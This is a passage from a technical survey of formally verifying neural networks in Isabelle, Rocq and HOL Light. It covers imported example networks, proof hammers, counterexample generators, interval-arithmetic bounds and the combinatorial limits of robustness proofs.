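After the import, the library proves some facts about the definition, for example that the layers fit together and that every activation function is known. The setting nn_proof_mode determines how far these proofs can be trusted. With "eval", Isabelle generates a program, runs it and accepts the result. With "safe", it avoids the code generator. With "sorry", it accepts the facts without proof, and with "skip", it omits them. The compass examples use "eval" during the import, so an auditor who wants a proof without generated code would have to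 change the setting and rerun them.

### What four test inputs can show

The compass network classifies a 3 × 3 black-and-white image of an arrow as pointing north-west, north-east, south-east or south-west. It has nine inputs, three hidden neurons and four outputs, with 46 weights and biases in total. Its activations are linear, meaning they pass values on unchanged.

To check the imported network against the original, Brucker and Stell save TensorFlow's outputs for four test inputs, load them into Isabelle and prove that the formal network's outputs agree with them to within 0.001. They need some tolerance because TensorFlow rounds and Isabelle doesn't. A further lemma tightens the tolerance to 0.000001.

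This is a good way to catch large mistakes. If the importer read the bytes of the weight above in the opposite order, it would get about −1.2 × 10²¹, and the comparison would almost certainly fail. But it can miss smaller mistakes. Because its activations are linear, the network is an affine function of nine variables, and it takes at least ten inputs to determine such a function.

The library also proves that the network classifies these four arrows correctly, with 1 for a black pixel:

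> north-west: 111 / 110 / 101
> north-east: 111 / 011 / 101
> south-east: 101 / 011 / 111
> south-west: 101 / 110 / 111

These are probably also the four test inputs. If so, the comparison would pass even if the importer swapped the weights for the top-left pixel with those for the centre, because the corners and the centre are black in every image and all four outputs would stay the same. Adding the north-west and south-east images pixel by pixel also gives the same total as adding the other two, so for an affine function any three of the outputs determine the fourth, and there are in effect only three independent tests.

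A better choice for this network would be the blank image and the nine images with a single black pixel. The output for the blank image gives the constant term, and subtracting it from each of the other outputs gives the effect of one pixel. Ignoring rounding, agreement within 0.001 on these ten inputs would guarantee agreement within 0.017 on every image with pixel values between 0 and 1. A network with ReLUs can't be checked this way, because each combination of active and inactive neurons has its own affine function.

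Comparing scores is also much stricter than comparing classes. The library includes copies of the compass network that Brucker and Stell entered by hand, and their weights differ between the graph and list examples. Both copies classify the north-west arrow correctly, but the winning score is 1.10 in one and 5.44 in the other. For the graph example, Isabelle proves that the hand-entered network equals the imported one. The list example has no such theorem, although it imports from a file with the same name, so its hand-entered copy may come from a different training run. The classification results are unaffected because they concern the imported network, but Isabelle would not warn someone who proved a theorem about the wrong copy.

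The lemma with the tighter tolerance covers the whole test file in one statement, but it has its own loophole because it uses zip to pair inputs with predictions. If some predictions are missing, Isabelle never checks the leftover inputs, and if the prediction file is empty, the lemma is true of any network. The four separate statements at 0.001 refer to each row by number, so a missing row would cause a problem there instead of being skipped. Anyone relying on the single statement should check that both files have the same number of rows.

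### A list of affine pieces in Rocq

*Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq* (Aleksandrov and Völlinger, 2023) also represents a network as a sequence of layers, but it uses dependent types instead of the size checks in Isabelle's list version. Its main contribution is a function that turns the whole network into a list of pieces. Each piece consists of a region, defined by linear inequalities, and an affine function that gives the network's output there.

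For the network with two ReLU neurons from the first section, the list has four pieces:

| Region | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ ≤ 2x₁ and x₂ ≥ x₁ | 2x₁ − x₂ | x₂ − x₁ |
| x₂ ≤ 2x₁ and x₂ ≤ x₁ | 2x₁ − x₂ | 0 |
| x₂ ≥ 2x₁ and x₂ ≥ x₁ | 0 | x₂ − x₁ |
| x₂ ≥ 2x₁ and x₂ ≤ x₁ | 0 | 0 |

The regions share their edges because Aleksandrov and Völlinger allow only ≤ and ≥, which suits linear-programming tools. Every such list therefore comes with a proof that the pieces agree where they overlap. For example, at x₂ = 2x₁ the score for A is 0 on both sides. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 fails this condition at the jump, so the method excludes the step activation in Brucker and Stell's line classifier. It also excludes the sigmoid because that function is curved.

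The method builds a layer by combining every piece for one neuron with every piece for the next. To connect two layers, it pairs each piece of the first, y = Mx + b, with each piece of the second and rewrites the second piece's inequalities in terms of x, so c·y ≤ d becomes (cᵀM)x ≤ d − c·b. Because a ReLU has two pieces, each one doubles the list, and n ReLUs produce 2ⁿ pieces. A ReLU can double the cases in a robustness proof in much the same way.

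Some of these pieces are useless because their regions contain no points. Suppose a later layer includes the neuron max(h₁ + 1, 0), where h₁ is the score for A. Since h₁ is never negative, this neuron is always active. The method still doubles the list from four pieces to eight, and the four regions where the neuron would be inactive are empty. Aleksandrov and Völlinger keep such empty regions in the list.

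A proof about any single piece needs only linear arithmetic, which Rocq's `lra` tactic can handle. Aleksandrov and Völlinger leave the translation into `lra` goals for future work.

They do prove that the conversion is correct for any input that lies in one of the regions. For such an input, the list of pieces gives a certain output exactly when the network does. An empty list would satisfy this theorem trivially, so they note that a separate proof has to show that the regions cover every input. This should not be hard for ReLU networks, because they have already proved that connecting two layers loses no covered input.

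Their import route is more thoroughly verified than the Isabelle one. It starts from an ONNX file and uses a converter written mostly in Rocq, with a verified core. An earlier Rocq model by Bagnall and Stewart relied on a Python script with no guarantee of correctness.

HOL Light seems to have nothing comparable. Aleksandrov and Völlinger's survey of related work lists network models in Isabelle and Rocq but none in HOL Light. They weren't looking for HOL Light work in particular, so an example may exist. HOL Light's logic is unlikely to be the obstacle, since it is close to Isabelle's.

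### Theorems about what networks can represent

Some formal results about neural networks don't require importing a trained network. *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (Bryant, Woodcock and Foster, 2025) proves in Isabelle that the sigmoid is increasing and smooth, and gives a formula for all its derivatives. It then proves a version of the universal approximation theorem, the best-known result about what neural networks can represent.

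Their version concerns functions of one variable. Let f be continuous on an interval from a to b, and let σ be any bounded function that tends to 0 on the far left and 1 on the far right, as the sigmoid does. Then for every ε > 0 there are a whole number N and a slope w > 0 such that the network

g(x) = f(a)·σ(w(x − x₀)) + Σ (f(x_k) − f(x_{k−1}))·σ(w(x − x_k)), summing over k = 2, …, N + 1,

stays within ε of f on the whole interval. The points x₁ to x_{N+1} divide the interval into N equal parts, and x₀ lies one part to the left of a.

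The network approximates f with a staircase function. When w is large, each σ rises steeply from 0 to 1 near its own point x_k, and its coefficient is the change in f since the previous point. Errors arise because the sigmoids far from x haven't quite reached 0 or 1, and because f varies within each step. Bounding these two errors takes up about two thirds of the 1,350-line proof.

The proof also gives a sufficient network size. For a wavy function on the interval from 0 to 1 and an error of 0.01, Bryant and colleagues calculate N = 6,925 and a slope of about 61,000. A smaller network may also work, because the method gives only an upper limit on the size needed.

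In Bryant and colleagues' theorem, the weights come from the values of f, which the user has to know already. The theorem contains no training procedure, so it doesn't justify their remark that f can be "learned" by a network with one layer. For a task such as recognising handwritten digits, nobody has a formula for f, which is why people train networks.

The order of its quantifiers makes the universal approximation theorem useless for checking a trained network. The theorem has the form "for every f and every ε, there is a network g close to f". A user with a trained network needs to prove that this particular g is close to f, and g may be a bad network. The theorem would still hold if all 46 numbers in the compass network were set to zero, which would make that network useless as a classifier.

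## Finding proofs with hammers

After defining a network in the logic, the user has to prove lemmas about it, such as that the sizes of its layers match or that its list and matrix versions agree. Many of these lemmas follow in a few steps from facts already in the proof assistant's libraries, but it is hard to know which facts to use. When the user calls a hammer on a goal, it searches for these facts automatically and sends the goal to external provers. If one of them succeeds, the hammer tries to turn the result into a proof that the kernel accepts.

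### One lemma in four steps

The list-based networks in the previous section pair weights with inputs using zip, which can silently drop a weight. Suppose a user wants to show that this doesn't happen when the inputs come from a ReLU layer of the right size. Let ws be the list of weights and xs the numbers entering the ReLUs:

> If length ws = length xs,
> then length (zip ws (map relu xs)) = length ws.

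Here map relu xs applies relu to every entry of xs. *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (Bartl, Blanchette and Nipkow, 2025) describes how Isabelle's hammer, Sledgehammer, works. Sledgehammer would treat this lemma roughly as follows.

Sledgehammer starts by selecting facts, because a library can contain over 100,000, far too many for the external provers. Its manual, *Hammering Away* (Blanchette, 2025), gives a range of about 50 to 1,000 facts, depending on the prover. One selection method scores each fact by the constants it shares with the goal, with extra weight for unusual ones. The unusual constant here is relu, so its definition would score highly, although the proof doesn't need it because the lemma is true for any function in place of relu. Another method learns from earlier proofs, and Sledgehammer combines the two by default. *Magnushammer* (2023)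 calls selection Sledgehammer's major bottleneck, because the external provers often fail when they receive too few facts or too many.

Sledgehammer then translates the problem for the provers. Many of them use first-order logic, in which a function can't be an argument of another function, but relu is an argument of map. Sledgehammer therefore treats functions as ordinary objects and adds a symbol app for applying them, so map relu xs might become app(app(map, relu), xs). It also negates the goal, because the provers work by searching for a contradiction.

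The provers then run in parallel, for up to 30 seconds by default. For this lemma they need three facts:

> length (zip a b) = min (length a) (length b)
> length (map f a) = length a
> min n n = n

The facts about zip and map show that the zipped list has length min (length ws) (length xs). These two lengths are equal, so the minimum is length ws, which contradicts the negated goal.

Finally, Sledgehammer rebuilds the proof inside Isabelle. It usually keeps only the names of the facts used in the external proof and discards the rest because, as Paulson and colleagues explain, the provers' output is hard to interpret and frequently ambiguous. It passes the names to Metis, a smaller prover built into Isabelle, which searches for its own proof. This search is much easier with three facts than with a thousand. Isabelle then repeats each step of the Metis proof through the kernel. Sledgehammer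 also tries other tactics and suggests the fastest. For this lemma that would probably be simp, Isabelle's rewriting tactic, which already uses all three facts by default.

A lemma about networks of any depth usually needs induction on the list of layers, and hammers are bad at this. CoqHammer, the hammer for Rocq, never performs induction, according to its documentation, and *HybridProver* (2025) says that Sledgehammer "does not do induction very well". The user or a language model has to start the induction and then call the hammer on the cases. *Towards Automating Blockchain Consensus Verification with IsabeLLM* (Jones and Knottenbelt, 2026) describes a tool in which a language model writes the outline of the proof and Sledgehammer repairs the steps that fail.

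### Sledgehammer, CoqHammer and HOLyHammer

Sledgehammer can call more than a dozen provers. Some, such as E, SPASS, Vampire and Zipperposition, are strong on logic and equations but give Sledgehammer little or no support for arithmetic. Others, such as cvc5, veriT and Z3, are satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine logic with built-in procedures for arithmetic.

Isabelle's logic is richer than that of most of these provers, and the translation can lose information. Leaving out types makes the search faster, but it can produce a "proof" that confuses objects of different types, which Isabelle can't rebuild. Metis also can't infer that two functions are equal because they give the same result for every input, unless it receives this principle as an extra fact. A lemma that two models agree therefore needs the principle if it is stated as "f = g", but may not if it is stated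 as "f x = g x for every x". Bartl and colleagues made Sledgehammer retry failed proofs with the extra fact, and between 1% and 2% of the one-line proofs in their tests depended on it.

Metis has no built-in support for arithmetic, so a list of facts isn't enough for it to reconstruct some SMT solver proofs. Isabelle's smt tactic instead has the solver produce a certificate that records each step, then replays the steps through the kernel. It could do this only for Z3 and veriT until 2025, when Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues added cvc5 (*Improving the SMT Proof Reconstruction Pipeline in Isabelle/HOL*). This is useful partly because cvc5 is under active development and veriT is not, as Blanchette notes in a message quoted in Paulson's *Architecture problem* (2025). Sledgehammer is part of Isabelle and still gains features.

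CoqHammer calls Vampire, E, Z3 and CVC4, an older relative of cvc5. Its translation has to change more, because Rocq's logic has dependent types and the provers' logics don't. The translation is neither sound nor complete, so a prover can prove something that doesn't follow in Rocq, or fail to prove something that does. The provers also use classical logic, in which every statement is true or false, and Rocq assumes this only if the user adds it as an axiom. CoqHammer has to rebuild every proof inside Rocq with its own tactic, sauto, so a mistaken proof fails at that stage. The user then replaces the hammer call with the suggested sauto command, which needs no external prover.

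According to the documentation, CoqHammer works best on goals close to first-order logic and with lemmas from the standard library or similar ones, but is weak on higher-order functions and sophisticated dependent types. Aleksandrov and Völlinger's Rocq model of a network uses dependent types for its layers, so it is probably a harder target than a model made of plain lists. By default, sauto also calls lia, Rocq's tactic for whole-number arithmetic, but not lra, which handles real numbers. A user whose goals involve real weights has to add lra as an option. CoqHammer is still maintained, and Rocq's *package coq-hammer* (2025) lists a version for Rocq 9.1 from November 2025.

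Cezary Kaliszyk and Josef Urban built HOLyHammer, the hammer for HOL Light, in the early 2010s, and the Kepler project's library was one of its main test sets. It selects lemmas by machine learning, translates the problem to first-order logic and calls provers such as Vampire, E and Z3. It then rebuilds the proof from the facts the prover used, with HOL Light tactics such as MESON. Translation is simpler than in Rocq because HOL Light has no dependent types. HOLyHammer seems to have had no recent release for HOL Light, although a version exists for HOL4, a related system. HOL Light users today will probably have to choose lemmas by hand and give them to MESON.

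### How often hammers succeed

The usual test is to take theorems from a library, remove their proofs and see how many the hammer can prove again. In 2010 Böhme and Nipkow tested Sledgehammer this way on 1,240 Isabelle goals with three provers, and it proved 48%. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) calls the results "astounding" and suggests that proving the same goals by hand might take years of work. A survey, *QED at Large* (2020), reports success rates of 44.5% for CoqHammer on the Coq standard library, about 40% for HOL Light and up to 70% for Isabelle. The CoqHammer and HOL Light figures are now mainly of historical interest, since both the provers and the libraries have changed.

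Newer results for Sledgehammer come from tests on the Archive of Formal Proofs, Isabelle's main collection of user-written proofs. *Seventeen Provers Under the Hammer* (Desharnais, Vukmirović and colleagues, 2022) compared provers on goals from 50 of its libraries. Bartl and colleagues took 5,000 goals from the same 50 libraries and ran E, Vampire and Zipperposition. The provers found 3,373 proofs, and Sledgehammer rebuilt 3,209, or 64% of all the goals. It failed to rebuild the other 164, about one in twenty. A user would probably do better, because the test left out the SMT solvers and tried only the Metis tactic in the one-line proofs.

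Lachnitt and colleagues tested the SMT solvers on Desharnais and colleagues' 5,000 goals. With 1,024 selected facts per goal, cvc5 proved 2,924 and Isabelle rebuilt 2,906 of these proofs, covering 58% of the goals. They allowed a generous five minutes to find each proof and twenty to rebuild it. They also ran Sledgehammer on Isabelle's own library with a 10-second limit for the smt tactic, which is closer to normal use. Sledgehammer called the tactic 267 times. Isabelle rebuilt 257 of the proofs with veriT, 243 with cvc5 and 119 with Z3, and all three failed on only four goals. veriT did better than cvc5 here because its certificates are smaller and quicker to replay.

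These percentages overstate how much a hammer will do in a new project. *QED at Large* points out that they don't reflect projects that are still changing, where users reformulate their goals as they explore. Library theorems are also already known to be provable, and the lemmas they need are usually available. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes Sledgehammer's performance on its software-verification goals as "far from satisfactory". Sledgehammer was still useful there because an automatic search could often reduce a goal to a simpler one that Sledgehammer could prove.

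### Structural lemmas and numerical bounds

Proofs about networks involve two kinds of goal. The first is structural lemmas, which state that dimensions match, that running two groups of layers in turn gives the same result as running the combined list, or that two models agree. These lemmas are about lists, functions and matrices, like much of the material in the libraries, so the published success rates are a reasonable guide to how often hammers will prove them. Selecting facts also helps with such goals. When Lachnitt and colleagues raised the number of facts per goal from 16 to 1,024, cvc5 proved 2,924 goals instead of 1,327.

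A bound on a particular network is a very different goal. The vancomycin network described earlier, for example, has 9,089 weights and biases. To prove that its dose is never too high, the user has to replace the network's name with its definition. Plain substitution gives every neuron in the second layer its own copy of the first layer, so the goal contains about 57,000 constants. Naming the intermediate values avoids the copying, but the goal still contains all 9,089 numbers. Any ReLUs also add case splits.

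Proving a network bound takes the definitions of the network and of max, and a great deal of arithmetic. Little of the difficulty is in finding the right lemma, so more library facts would only get in the way. Provers such as E and Vampire, as Sledgehammer uses them, have to derive the arithmetic from general facts about numbers. An SMT solver can do the arithmetic and the case splits directly, but Isabelle then has to replay the solver's certificate. Lachnitt and colleagues found that when replay fails, it is often because Isabelle runs out of time on steps that leave out their justification or are hard to check. Their example of a hard-to-check step is la_generic, a rule for linear inequalities. A certificate for a network bound would consist largely of linear inequalities.

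No published evaluation seems to have tried a hammer on robustness goals, so the claim that hammers would do badly on them is an inference from how the tools work. Differences between test sets offer some support for it. Lachnitt and colleagues note that standard SMT benchmarks often contain huge nested conjunctions, whereas goals from Isabelle do not. A network bound is also a huge nested conjunction, so a high success rate on Isabelle's libraries is poor evidence that a hammer could prove one.

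Small networks are an exception. The robustness statement for the two-neuron network at ε = 0.1 contains only two variables, two uses of max and a few inequalities. After the user unfolds the definitions, an SMT solver should prove it easily, and Isabelle should be able to check the certificate with little difficulty.

For larger networks, a hammer can help with the part of the proof that doesn't involve the weights. This part is a structural lemma that if each layer maps one box in a sequence into the next, the whole network maps the first box into the last. Its proof is an induction on the list of layers, with short steps that suit a hammer. The interval tactics in the next section can then check that each layer does map its box into the next.

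### What failure looks like

Most failed attempts end in a timeout. This may mean that the selection missed an essential fact or included too many useless ones, that the goal needs induction, or that the goal is false. Blanchette suggests first simplifying the goal with auto, Isabelle's general-purpose tactic, or reducing the number of facts to 25 or 50. Users can also add a lemma by name if they suspect it is relevant. The version of Isabelle matters too. Jones and Knottenbelt found that Sledgehammer struggled with the intermediate steps of two of their lemmas in Isabelle2022 but solved those steps every time in Isabelle2025.

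Sometimes a prover succeeds but Isabelle can't rebuild the proof. Sledgehammer then reports "One-line proof reconstruction failed", or Metis times out. In a geometry example from Bartl and colleagues, the solver cvc5 proved a lemma about midpoints using four facts, but Metis couldn't find a proof from them within a second. The facts were about arbitrary points, and Metis had to find which points to put into each one. Once the facts named the points in the lemma, Metis took 50 milliseconds. Since Isabelle2025, Sledgehammer tries this by default when the ordinary attempt fails. This first requires one successful Metis run, for which Sledgehammer allows five seconds instead of one. In the tests, this method rebuilt 44 proofs that the ordinary attempt had not.

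A rebuilt proof can also fail later. Jones and Knottenbelt name Metis calls as a common reason why a finished file takes too long to check. In *SMT reconstruction failures*, Huch (2025) describes a proof in the Archive of Formal Proofs that stopped working after changes to Isabelle and the archive, though it only had to show that two matrices have the same top-left entry. Anyone who plans to keep a proof about a network for years should allow time for such repairs.

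Success can also be misleading. If the hypotheses are contradictory, as with the mistyped input range earlier, the external provers may prove the goal at once. Sledgehammer can report that the facts it used are inconsistent, but a user shouldn't rely on this. A surprisingly quick proof of a difficult property is a good reason to test the hypotheses.

### Testing a goal for counterexamples

A hammer normally gives no useful answer when the goal is false. *QED at Large* contrasts hammers with counterexample generators, which can show the user what is wrong. Isabelle has two well-known ones, Nitpick and Quickcheck, which run in seconds.

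Nitpick looks for counterexamples in which each type has only a few values. It is good at finding what Hou (2026) calls missing assumptions in *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover*. If the user forgets the hypothesis length ws = length xs in the zip lemma, one weight and an empty list of inputs are enough to refute the lemma. Real numbers are harder because there are infinitely many of them. Nitpick represents them by a few fractions, and the sums inside a trained network soon fall outside that set. For example, the compass network contains the weight −11993983/5000000, and Nitpick is unlikely to find a counterexample that depends on calculating with it exactly.

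Quickcheck runs the goal as a program on many inputs. For real variables it uses fractions with small numerators and denominators and calculates with them exactly, so any counterexample it finds to a property of a ReLU network with fractional weights is genuine. For the two-neuron network at ε = 0.25, Quickcheck could find the input (3/4, 5/4), for which B wins. It can't test a sigmoid network this way, because Isabelle has no exact way to evaluate the exponential function on real numbers. It also can't test a statement such as "there is a real number K such that...", because it would have to try every K.

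Even for a ReLU network, Quickcheck may waste most of its tests, because it discards any test that doesn't satisfy the hypotheses. If the network has nine inputs, and each has to lie in a range that contains a tenth of the values Quickcheck tries, only about one random test in a billion is kept. The user can avoid this by rewriting each input as x̂ + ε·t, with t cut off at −1 and 1. Every t then gives an allowed input, and simple values such as −1 and 1 give the corners of the box. In the two-neuron example, t = (−1, 1) gives the counterexample (3/4, 5/4).

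A property can be false even if Quickcheck finds no counterexample. At ε = 0.2, the two-neuron network violates robustness at exactly one point of the box, (0.8, 1.2), where the two scores are equal. Random tests inside the box would never reach it. In a network with hundreds of inputs, the bad inputs can be just as hard to hit, and the specialised verifiers search for them much more effectively. Quickcheck is most useful earlier, for catching errors such as a reversed inequality or a swapped pair of inputs before anyone starts a long proof.

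## Proving numerical bounds by computation inside the prover

Quickcheck tests only some of the inputs in a box, but interval arithmetic covers all of them by calculating with a lower and an upper bound in place of each number. For example, if x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, then 2x lies between 1.8 and 2.2. A user can define this calculation inside a proof assistant, prove that its bounds are always correct, and then run it on a trained network.

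### One theorem for every network

Take the two-neuron network from the first section, with both inputs between 0.9 and 1.1. The smallest value of 2x₁ − x₂ comes from the lower bound for x₁, which has a positive weight, and the upper bound for x₂, which has a negative one. The largest value comes from the opposite bounds:

2x₁ − x₂ lies between 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7 and 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3
x₂ − x₁ lies between 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2

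ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives valid bounds on its output. The score for A is therefore between 0.7 and 1.3, and the score for B is between 0 and 0.2. A always scores higher, so the network is robust at ε = 0.1. Unlike the earlier proof of this fact, this one doesn't need to split into two cases.

For a larger network, a tactic could prove each of these bounds separately, but the proof would need at least one step for every weight. Proof by computation avoids writing out those steps. The user defines a function check(N, B, c) that calculates bounds for the network N on the box B. It returns "true" if the lower bound for class c is above the upper bound for every other class. The user then proves one theorem about it:

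> For every network N, box B and class c, if check(N, B, c) = true, then N assigns class c to every input in B.

The proof is by induction on the layers, like that of the structural lemma at the end of the discussion of hammers. For a particular network, the remaining goal is check(N, B, c) = true with the network's weights filled in. This goal contains no variables, so the proof assistant can calculate the left-hand side instead of searching for a proof. After retraining, the user repeats the calculation but does not have to prove the theorem again.

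If the answer is "false", the theorem gives no information. The property may be false, or the bounds may be too wide to prove it.

### What runs the calculation

In all three systems, the kernel can verify the theorem about `check`. The systems differ in how they evaluate the left-hand side, and therefore in what else the user has to trust.

| System | Tools | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
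| Isabelle | code_simp | The kernel, which checks every step |
| Isabelle | normalization, eval, approximation | The kernel, the code generator and the compiled code |
| Rocq | vm_compute | The kernel, including a bytecode machine |
| Rocq | native_compute | The kernel and the OCaml compiler |
| Rocq | lra, CoqInterval | The kernel and whichever evaluator the tactic uses |
| HOL Light | Conversions, REAL_ARITH, the Kepler interval methods | The kernel, which checks every step |

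Isabelle's code_simp method evaluates an expression by rewriting it with the definitions, which is slow. The other two evaluation methods, eval and normalization, translate the definitions into ML and run them. Eval is usually faster but needs a goal without variables, while normalization can also simplify expressions that contain them. Isabelle accepts the results of both through an oracle, which turns them into theorems without a kernel proof. Isabelle tags each theorem produced this way and can list the tags on request.

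Brucker and Stell warn that the safety of eval depends on how the user configures the code generator. For example, the user can tell the generator to replace a function in the logic with an ML function, and the kernel doesn't check that the two agree.

The approximation method is Isabelle's ready-made interval tactic. It proves bounds on expressions with real variables and supports max and the exponential function, so it can handle both ReLU and sigmoid networks. Its developers proved in Isabelle that the function computing the bounds is correct, but the method runs that function as generated code.

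Rocq's logic treats two expressions that evaluate to the same result as interchangeable, so its kernel needs an evaluator. vm_compute makes the kernel use a fast bytecode machine, and native_compute compiles the expression to machine code. Rocq treats both as ordinary kernel checking, so neither leaves an oracle tag, but the user then has to trust a larger kernel.

The lra tactic combines an untrusted search with a verified checker. In the second case of the original robustness proof, the goal was 3x₁ − 2x₂ > 0, given x₁ ≥ 0.9 and x₂ ≤ 1.1. The search only has to find the multipliers 3 and 2. Three times the first bound plus twice the second gives 3x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ 2.7 − 2.2 = 0.5, and the checker, which has been proved correct in Rocq, confirms the sum.

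CoqInterval is the Rocq counterpart of Isabelle's `approximation` method. It can use the processor's floating-point numbers, which adds the processor to the trusted base. A user may have to write max(x, 0) as (x + |x|)/2, which loosens the bounds. For x between −1 and 1, the rewritten form gives −0.5 to 1 instead of 0 to 1.

HOL Light evaluates an expression t with a conversion, a function that uses the primitive rules to build a theorem t = t′, where t′ is simpler. REAL_ARITH, which also works through the primitive rules, proves linear inequalities and splits any max into cases, so it should prove the two-neuron theorem directly.

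The Kepler project needed much heavier calculations because it had to prove nearly a thousand non-linear inequalities, most in six variables or fewer. Alexey Solovyev and Thomas Hales wrote a tool in which a fast, unverified search decides how to divide the domain, and HOL Light then proves the inequality on each part using primitive rules. The calculations took about 5,000 processor-hours in total, according to the published account of the proof. The tool uses derivatives to get tight bounds, so it suits smooth functions such as the sigmoid but not ReLU, which has a corner at zero.

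### A line classifier with four pixels

The second example in Brucker and Stell's library classifies 2 × 2 pixel images as showing a horizontal line, a vertical line or no line. Pixel values run from 0 for white to 1 for black. The network has 4 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 3 outputs, with 131 weights and biases in total. Each hidden neuron uses a step function, which gives 0 for inputs of 0 or less and 1 for positive inputs.

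Isabelle reduces the whole network to a formula in one quantity:

y = 2(x₃ + 2x₂ + 4x₁ + 8x₀)

Write [y > 5] for the number that is 1 if y > 5 and 0 otherwise. The scores for the two kinds of line are then

[y > 5] − [y > 7] + [y > 23] − [y > 25]
[y > 9] − [y > 11] + [y > 19] − [y > 21]

and the score for "no line" is 1 minus their sum. The first score is 1 when y lies in (5, 7] or (23, 25], and the second when y lies in (9, 11] or (19, 21]. If the library lists the pixels row by row, the first is the score for a horizontal line and the second for a vertical one.

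For a black-and-white image, y/2 is the number whose binary digits are the pixels from x₀ to x₃. The horizontal lines are numbers 3 and 12, and the vertical lines are 5 and 10. In effect, the network gives each of the sixteen images a number and looks it up. Few trained networks would reduce to a rule this simple.

The formula makes it easy to calculate how much noise the network tolerates. Consider the horizontal line with x₃ = x₂ = 1 and the other two pixels white, for which y = 6. Suppose every pixel can change by up to d but has to stay between 0 and 1. Darkening the white pixels adds at most 2(4 + 8)d = 24d to y, and lightening the black ones subtracts at most 2(1 + 2)d = 6d. The class stays the same as long as 6 + 24d ≤ 7, so the exact limit is d = 1/24, or about 0.042. The library proves 0.04. The same calculation works for the other three lines:

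| Black pixels | y without noise | Range of y with noise d | Exact limit | Noise in the library's lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃, x₂ | 6 | 6 − 6d to 6 + 24d | d ≤ 1/24 | 0.04 |
| x₁, x₀ | 24 | 24 − 24d to 24 + 6d | d < 1/24 | 0.04 |
| x₃, x₁ | 10 | 10 − 10d to 10 + 20d | d ≤ 1/20 | 0.05 |
| x₂, x₀ | 20 | 20 − 20d to 20 + 10d | d < 1/20 | 0.04 on black pixels, 0.1 on white |

For the list version of the network, Brucker and Stell prove each of these lemmas with a single call to simp, because the bounds on the pixels decide all eight comparisons in the formula. For the matrix version, the direct proofs of the same statements use normalization followed by a small solver for linear arithmetic, and they also depend on compiled code. The import ran with "eval" in both versions, so an auditor of the list proofs should still check for oracle tags.

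None of the four lemmas covers an image without a line, although twelve of the sixteen black-and-white images have none. The network tolerates less noise on some of these. If only x₂ is black, then y = 4, and darkening each of the three white pixels by at most d adds at most 2(1 + 4 + 8)d = 26d to y. The limit is therefore d = 1/26, or about 0.038. With the three white pixels at 0.04, y is 5.04 and the network classifies the image as a horizontal line, so a fifth lemma for this image with the usual noise of 0.04 would be false.

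The lemmas also cover only about 0.003% of all possible inputs. The formula covers the rest, but some of its results are strange. For example, a plain light grey image, with every pixel at 0.2, gives y = 6, so the network classifies it as a horizontal line. The library proves that exactly one output is 1 for every input, including this one.

Brucker and Stell give their own example of a misclassified image, in which a pixel value of 0.05 makes the network report a horizontal line where a person would probably see none. The formula doesn't reproduce this if the other three pixels are pure black or white, because changing one white pixel to 0.05 adds at most 0.8 to y, and y for every black-and-white image is at least 1 away from the nearest threshold. The picture may come from a different version of the network, or its other pixels may also be slightly grey.

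### When the cases multiply

The proof that exactly one output is 1 has to cover combinations of the eight comparisons. Each comparison is true or false, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but only nine are possible because, for example, y can't be above 7 without also being above 5. Linear arithmetic rules out the other 247.

A ReLU network usually has no single quantity like y that orders its neurons. Each undecided ReLU (one whose input could be positive or negative) can therefore double the number of cases, so n of them can give 2ⁿ cases. If all 192 hidden neurons in the vancomycin network were undecided ReLUs, there would be about 6 × 10⁵⁷ cases.

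Calculating interval bounds first can reduce this number by showing that some ReLUs are always active, as the first one is in the two-neuron example. Discarding impossible combinations early also helps. If a network has two inputs and forty ReLUs in its first layer, each ReLU switches on or off along a line in the input plane. Forty lines divide the plane into at most 821 regions, so nearly all of the trillion combinations are impossible.

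Better bookkeeping can't remove the problem in general. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) notes that verification is NP-complete even in simple cases. Problems in NP have solutions that can be checked quickly; here a solution is a counterexample, which can be checked by running the network once. A method that solved any NP-complete problem quickly in every case would do the same for all problems in NP. No such method is known, and most researchers expect that none exists.

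Verification is this hard because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. The expression

max(½ − x, 0) + max(x − ½, 0)

equals |x − ½|. For x between 0 and 1, it is ½ only when x is exactly 0 or 1, so a condition on this value forces x to act as "false" or "true". "Not a" is then 1 − a, and "a or b or c" is 1 − max(1 − a − b − c, 0). A verifier that could always decide quickly whether some input satisfies such conditions could also solve any puzzle made of these pieces, and puzzles of this form are a standard NP-complete problem.

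This also limits what better proof search can achieve. Most researchers believe that for some of these puzzles, every proof that no solution exists is extremely long. If so, some true robustness theorems have no short proof in any of the three systems, so no hammer or language model could find one. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify, especially on a small box where few ReLUs are undecided.

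### When the intervals are too wide

Interval arithmetic avoids the cases because it processes each neuron once, but it ignores how the neurons' values are related. For example, if two neurons both calculate max(x, 0) and the output subtracts one from the other, the output is always 0. For x between 0 and 1, each neuron has the range 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic bounds the output between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1.

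The line classifier has the same structure. Its first score contains [y > 5] − [y > 7], which is always 0 or 1. If the box allows any y, interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1 for this difference and −2 to 2 for the whole score, so it can't prove that exactly one output is 1. It can still prove the four noise lemmas, where the bounds on y determine the result of every comparison.

The error from interval arithmetic can grow with depth. Suppose a layer turns the pair (a, b) into (a + b, a − b). Two such layers give (2a, 2b). If a and b lie between −1 and 1, the results lie between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4, which is twice as wide. Each further pair of layers doubles this ratio, so after twenty layers the bounds are 1,024 times too wide.

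A user can narrow the bounds by splitting the box. Calculating x − x separately on k equal parts of the range from 0 to 1 shrinks the bounds to −1/k and 1/k. Proving that the output is within 0.01 of zero then takes 100 parts, and no finite number of parts is enough to prove that it is exactly zero. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing each of the five inputs of the vancomycin network into 100 parts gives ten billion boxes.

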